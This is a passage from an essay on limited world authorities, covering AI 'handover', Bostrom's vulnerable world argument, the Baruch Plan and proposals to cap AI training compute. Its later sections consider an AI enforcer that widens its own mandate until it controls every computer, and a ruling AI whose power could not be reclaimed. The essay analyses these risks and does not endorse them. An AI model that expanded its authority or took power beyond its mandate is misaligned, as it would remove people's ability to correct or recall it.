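Amodei's distinction is close to the one Erman and Furendal draw between the highest authority and an agency with a mandate. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and everyone agrees that the car should avoid crashes. The example therefore gives limited support to handing over more decisions, although supporters often use it, arguing that people should use self-driving cars if they prove safer than human drivers. Mills also cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei described one possible future economy, where AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. An AI with that job would be deciding who deserved what, which is much closer to governing than driving a car is.

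In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) thinks Amodei's writings and other Anthropic leaders' statements still suggest support for a handover. He cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people working on AI safety support a handover, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public.

Many people in the industry may expect AI to rule without wanting it to. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Such people might put up with a ruling AI without believing it had any right to rule. If they also built it, they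 would be choosing a ruler for billions of people who never agreed that the outcome was inevitable.

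## An authority limited to a few tasks

People might tolerate a world authority more readily if it did very little. It could prevent wars, stop anyone from building a technology that might kill everyone, and leave schools, courts and almost everything else to separate states. This division is attractive because a state can run its own schools but can't prevent a war between two other states.

The simplest limited authority is Bostrom's unobtrusive machine, which enforces only a few background conditions. It is still a singleton, because nobody could stop it from doing more. Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to assume that a superintelligent machine would expand its powers the way human bureaucracies tend to.

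The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed a different kind of limit in *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992). He would divide the sovereignty that states now hold among towns, provinces, states, regions and the world, with no level supreme over the others. Hobbes and Kant thought such a division impossible, because someone must have the last word when two levels disagree. Pogge replied that countries with divided powers have worked well enough even though no one in them always has the last word. His world would not be a singleton if each level could resist the others. But if the world level had the only large robot army, it could overrule the other levels whatever the constitution said, and the world would be a singleton.

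Wendt's loose world state could rely on national armies, somewhat as NATO does, and make decisions through public debate instead of a single government. But Wendt insists that the people who control organised force act as a team and never decide separately to use it. Such a state might still not be a singleton, because soldiers who would obey its orders to stop an invasion might refuse to collect a world tax. It would then lack the control over taxation that Bostrom's definition requires.

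Some scholars think even a limited authority is more than the world needs. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay by Campbell Craig, describes Anthony McGrew and David Held's view that stronger versions of today's international bodies could deal with global problems. Wendt objects that such bodies cannot stop a great power that decides to use force. The European Union, for example, could not prevent Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq.

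### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to want global enforcement even if nobody wants a world government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom thinks people would have destroyed many cities if they could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

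Bostrom calls the present world order semi-anarchic. States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

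The rest of the argument rules out the alternatives to what Bostrom calls preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop an attack before it happens. If governments kept a dangerous discovery secret, someone else might make it again. Restricting the materials would not work if they were as common as glass. Some attackers would not care about threats of punishment. Even if governments made most people kinder, a few exceptions would be enough to cause a disaster.

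If policing were left to separate states and one refused to do it, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, someone there could release a plague that killed billions elsewhere. A world institution would therefore need the power to compel every state to take part. It would also have to restrain the states themselves, because governments might attack out of fear of one another if a new weapon let whoever struck first win safely. Bostrom suggests that the institution could dismantle all such weapons and send inspectors, or keep an arsenal of its own to deter cheats.

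*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon capable of causing one, whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. The danger also depends on how many of them could get such a weapon. If it required skills that only 100,000 people had, and one in a million of those was willing to use it, the expected number of attackers would be 0.1. In that case, licensing laboratories and their equipment might be enough. Bostrom suggests letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine to make it. But if anyone could make the weapon in a kitchen, police who stopped 99.9 per cent of 8,000 attackers would still miss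 eight.

For cases like that, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the cost. If the AI flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million of them in the search for 8,000 attackers. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but this system would flag a thousand for each one.

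The main objection is that whoever ran the tags could use them to find critics of the government as easily as bomb-makers. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would make tyranny more likely even if it were never used. He replies that the system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Building one carefully in a calm period might also keep governments from building a worse one in a panic.

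He suggests designing the system so that several independent groups must agree before anyone can use it. Suppose five governments each hold one key, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling into bad hands. If every search needs all five keys, the chance that bad governments could spy on anyone they liked is one in 100,000, but there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one bad government could block the search for a real attacker. If any three keys are enough, the chance of each problem is about 0.9 per cent. These figures assume that nobody can get at the recordings without the keys, which would be hard to guarantee for a network that covered every person on Earth.

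Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not conclude that the world should build such a system. He says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, and that others would have to weigh it against the costs. The argument also leaves largely open who should be in charge. For its purposes, Bostrom says, one superpower that could impose the rules in an emergency would be enough, whether or not it had any right to impose them.

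### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority with a narrow mandate and great power. The proposal began with the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), written by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal with help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the committee did not think inspectors could control atomic programmes run by separate states. It wanted an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium supplies and run every dangerous plant itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

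The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that the authority own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security. It would license and inspect the rest, such as research reactors. It alone could study atomic explosives, so that it would know more than anyone it inspected. Ownership would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant the authority did not run would be a clear sign of cheating.

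The plants had to be on some country's territory, and that country could seize them. The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed spreading them among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Baruch estimated that a government that seized a plant might need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. Other countries would have that long to respond. The authority would not have been a singleton, since it could not have taxed anyone or moved a border, and a great power willing to risk war could have defied it.

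Baruch insisted that the permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, should not be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Acheson and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought this hardly mattered. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the other countries could go to war without the Council's permission. If they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not help them. This seems right for a great power, though a veto could have protected its smaller allies from sanctions.

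The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The United States would not give up its bombs on those terms. The Soviet Union also had reasons to refuse Baruch's plan, which began with a survey of Soviet uranium and let the Americans keep their bombs until a later stage. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

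The Soviet government also expected to be in a permanent minority. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947) reports Gromyko's complaint that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the authority's majority, which might make one-sided decisions about the Soviet economy. A fairer voting system would not have solved the problem of inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

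Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying four decades later that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and knew that Truman would not give up his bombs either. The commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council, and OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

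Some of the people behind the Baruch Plan may never have wanted it to succeed. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* says that its drafters quietly intended it to fail so that both countries could continue their atomic projects. Zaidi and Dafoe think the committee behind the earlier report sincerely believed in international control, but that Baruch's team would accept it only if the United States made no large sacrifice.

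*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when this would benefit humanity. It describes what they give up in arms control as largely symbolic. But the 1946 plan would have required the United States to give up its most powerful weapon and the Soviet Union to give up the secrecy that protected it.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial enforcement may be much more feasible than a monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, can inspect nuclear sites but has no forces to punish anyone. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and the agency deserves some of the credit. But North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The world has survived that failure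 but might not survive a single failure to stop an AI that could kill everyone.

### An authority for AI

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a proposal by Aaron Scher and others called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used to train any AI to 10²⁴ operations, far below what the leading companies already use. The coalition would also track AI chips, check how their owners used them and ban research that brought superintelligence closer, but existing AI could stay in use.

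Such an authority could enforce a limit on large data centres fairly well at first. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could count chips as they left the factory. An H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the limit, so inspectors could ignore very small groups of chips. A thousand smuggled chips would take only 29 days, but they would need a building and about as much electricity as a thousand homes.

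This would get harder as researchers found better methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year. The table shows how long it would take to train an equally capable AI if that rate continued.

| Years of better algorithms | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 79 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months | 9 years |
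| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days | 1 year |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.5 days | 40 days |

After six years, an authority that wanted to prevent the same AI from being built would have to monitor every chip. The ban on research is supposed to stop this, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to watch mathematicians and programmers as well as data centres. If AI systems could do the research themselves, the inspectors would also need to know what those systems were working on. A rule about a few hundred buildings could turn into one about what people may study, even if every official tried to stay within the mandate.

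Baruch expected his dividing line to move too, so he wanted the authority to keep re-examining which activities were dangerous as scientists made new discoveries. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee had hoped to separate safe uranium and plutonium from dangerous kinds by "denaturing" them, or adding forms of the elements that would make them unsuitable for bombs, but this proved unreliable as a safeguard. Separating safe from dangerous AI looks harder still, since the same model may write software for a hospital and help with a cyberattack.

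Yoshua Bengio's proposal to license the most advanced AI would allow more development, but the authority would have to judge what each model could do instead of just counting operations. Both proposals would also face the veto problem that divided Baruch from his critics. If the United States or China decided to build superintelligence anyway, it could veto any action by the Security Council, and other countries would have to choose between war, sabotage and letting it go ahead.

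### Strong enough for one rule

An authority that could stop the United States or China from building superintelligence could probably make them do many other things. They might ignore a weaker authority when it mattered most. This difficulty affects every proposal for a narrow but effective world authority.

One way around it might be to give the authority tools that work for only one purpose. Manufacturers could build AI chips that shut down unless the authority renewed their permission each month. The authority could then enforce its limits without an army. But once hospitals, power stations and armies all ran on AI, the authority could force a country to pay a tax or give up territory by threatening to switch off its chips. A mandate over AI therefore limits an authority's power less as AI becomes more important. An authority over atomic energy in 1946 would not have had this leverage,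 because atomic energy produced almost no useful power then.

Dispersing the authority's forces is a better answer. Suppose ten equally strong states supply all its soldiers, and it takes six of them to overpower one. Nine states that want to ban a dangerous kind of AI can enforce the ban against the tenth, but three that want a world tax cannot collect it from the rest. The authority could therefore enforce only rules that most of its members supported. This resembles Deudney's system of armed members that restrain one another, and it would let the authority act against a region that left to build banned AI.

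It would not protect an unpopular minority, which was Gromyko's complaint. It would also share the weaknesses of Deudney's system, since several members could join forces against the rest or one could outgrow them all.

Published limits can help if someone outside the authority can enforce them. In March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians in Libya but ruled out an occupation. NATO and its partners kept bombing until rebels overthrew Muammar Qaddafi. Russia, which had abstained, said NATO had exceeded its mandate. In October it joined China in vetoing a resolution on Syria and cited Libya as a reason. Having stretched one mandate, NATO's members could not get another. A world authority with its own forces could exceed its limits and still act again without anyone's permission.

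Courts can also let a limited mandate grow. The US Constitution allows Congress to regulate trade among the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat that an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, grew for use on his own farm. One farmer's wheat made no difference to the national market, but the Court reasoned that many farmers doing the same would. A world court could use the same reasoning to let a world authority regulate a single home computer.

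People may even have good reasons to want the mandate to grow. An authority that prevented all wars and did nothing else would have stopped Vietnam from driving the Khmer Rouge out of Cambodia. Because other countries could no longer rescue people from their own governments, the authority would come under pressure to do so itself. It would then need powers over how states treat their citizens, and someone would have to decide when to use them. Baruch hoped for this kind of growth. He thought states that learned to control atomic weapons could go on to control other weapons, much as someone who has learned the letter A can "learn the rest of the alphabet too".

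Founders could try to keep the authority from expanding by assigning enforcement to AI systems with a fixed mandate. Unlike officials, these systems might not want larger budgets or more important jobs. But a permanent limit of 10²⁴ operations would become useless within a few years if algorithms kept improving. If the founders instead told the AI to prevent "dangerous" research, the AI would decide what counted as dangerous, and it might conclude that it had to control every computer. Rost, too, expects an AI with a limited mandate to keep gaining tasks.

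If people could change the mandate, whoever controlled the changes could widen it. The founders might let a simple majority narrow the mandate, require near-unanimous agreement to widen it, and make any new power expire after a few years. That would slow expansion, but also slow the authority's response when better algorithms made its limit obsolete. Intelsat's members renegotiated their temporary charter because they still needed one another, which might not be true of an AI authority's members.

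A coalition with dispersed forces therefore has the best chance of staying limited, but it might fail against a member strong enough to cheat. A national project could promise to enforce only a ban on dangerous AI, but foreigners would have to trust every later government to keep the promise. A company could make the same promise, though it might earn more by taking on other tasks. A ruling AI might be able to stop every state from building dangerous AI and have no other goals. People would need to be sure it had no other goals before giving it power, because they could not take the power back if they were wrong.
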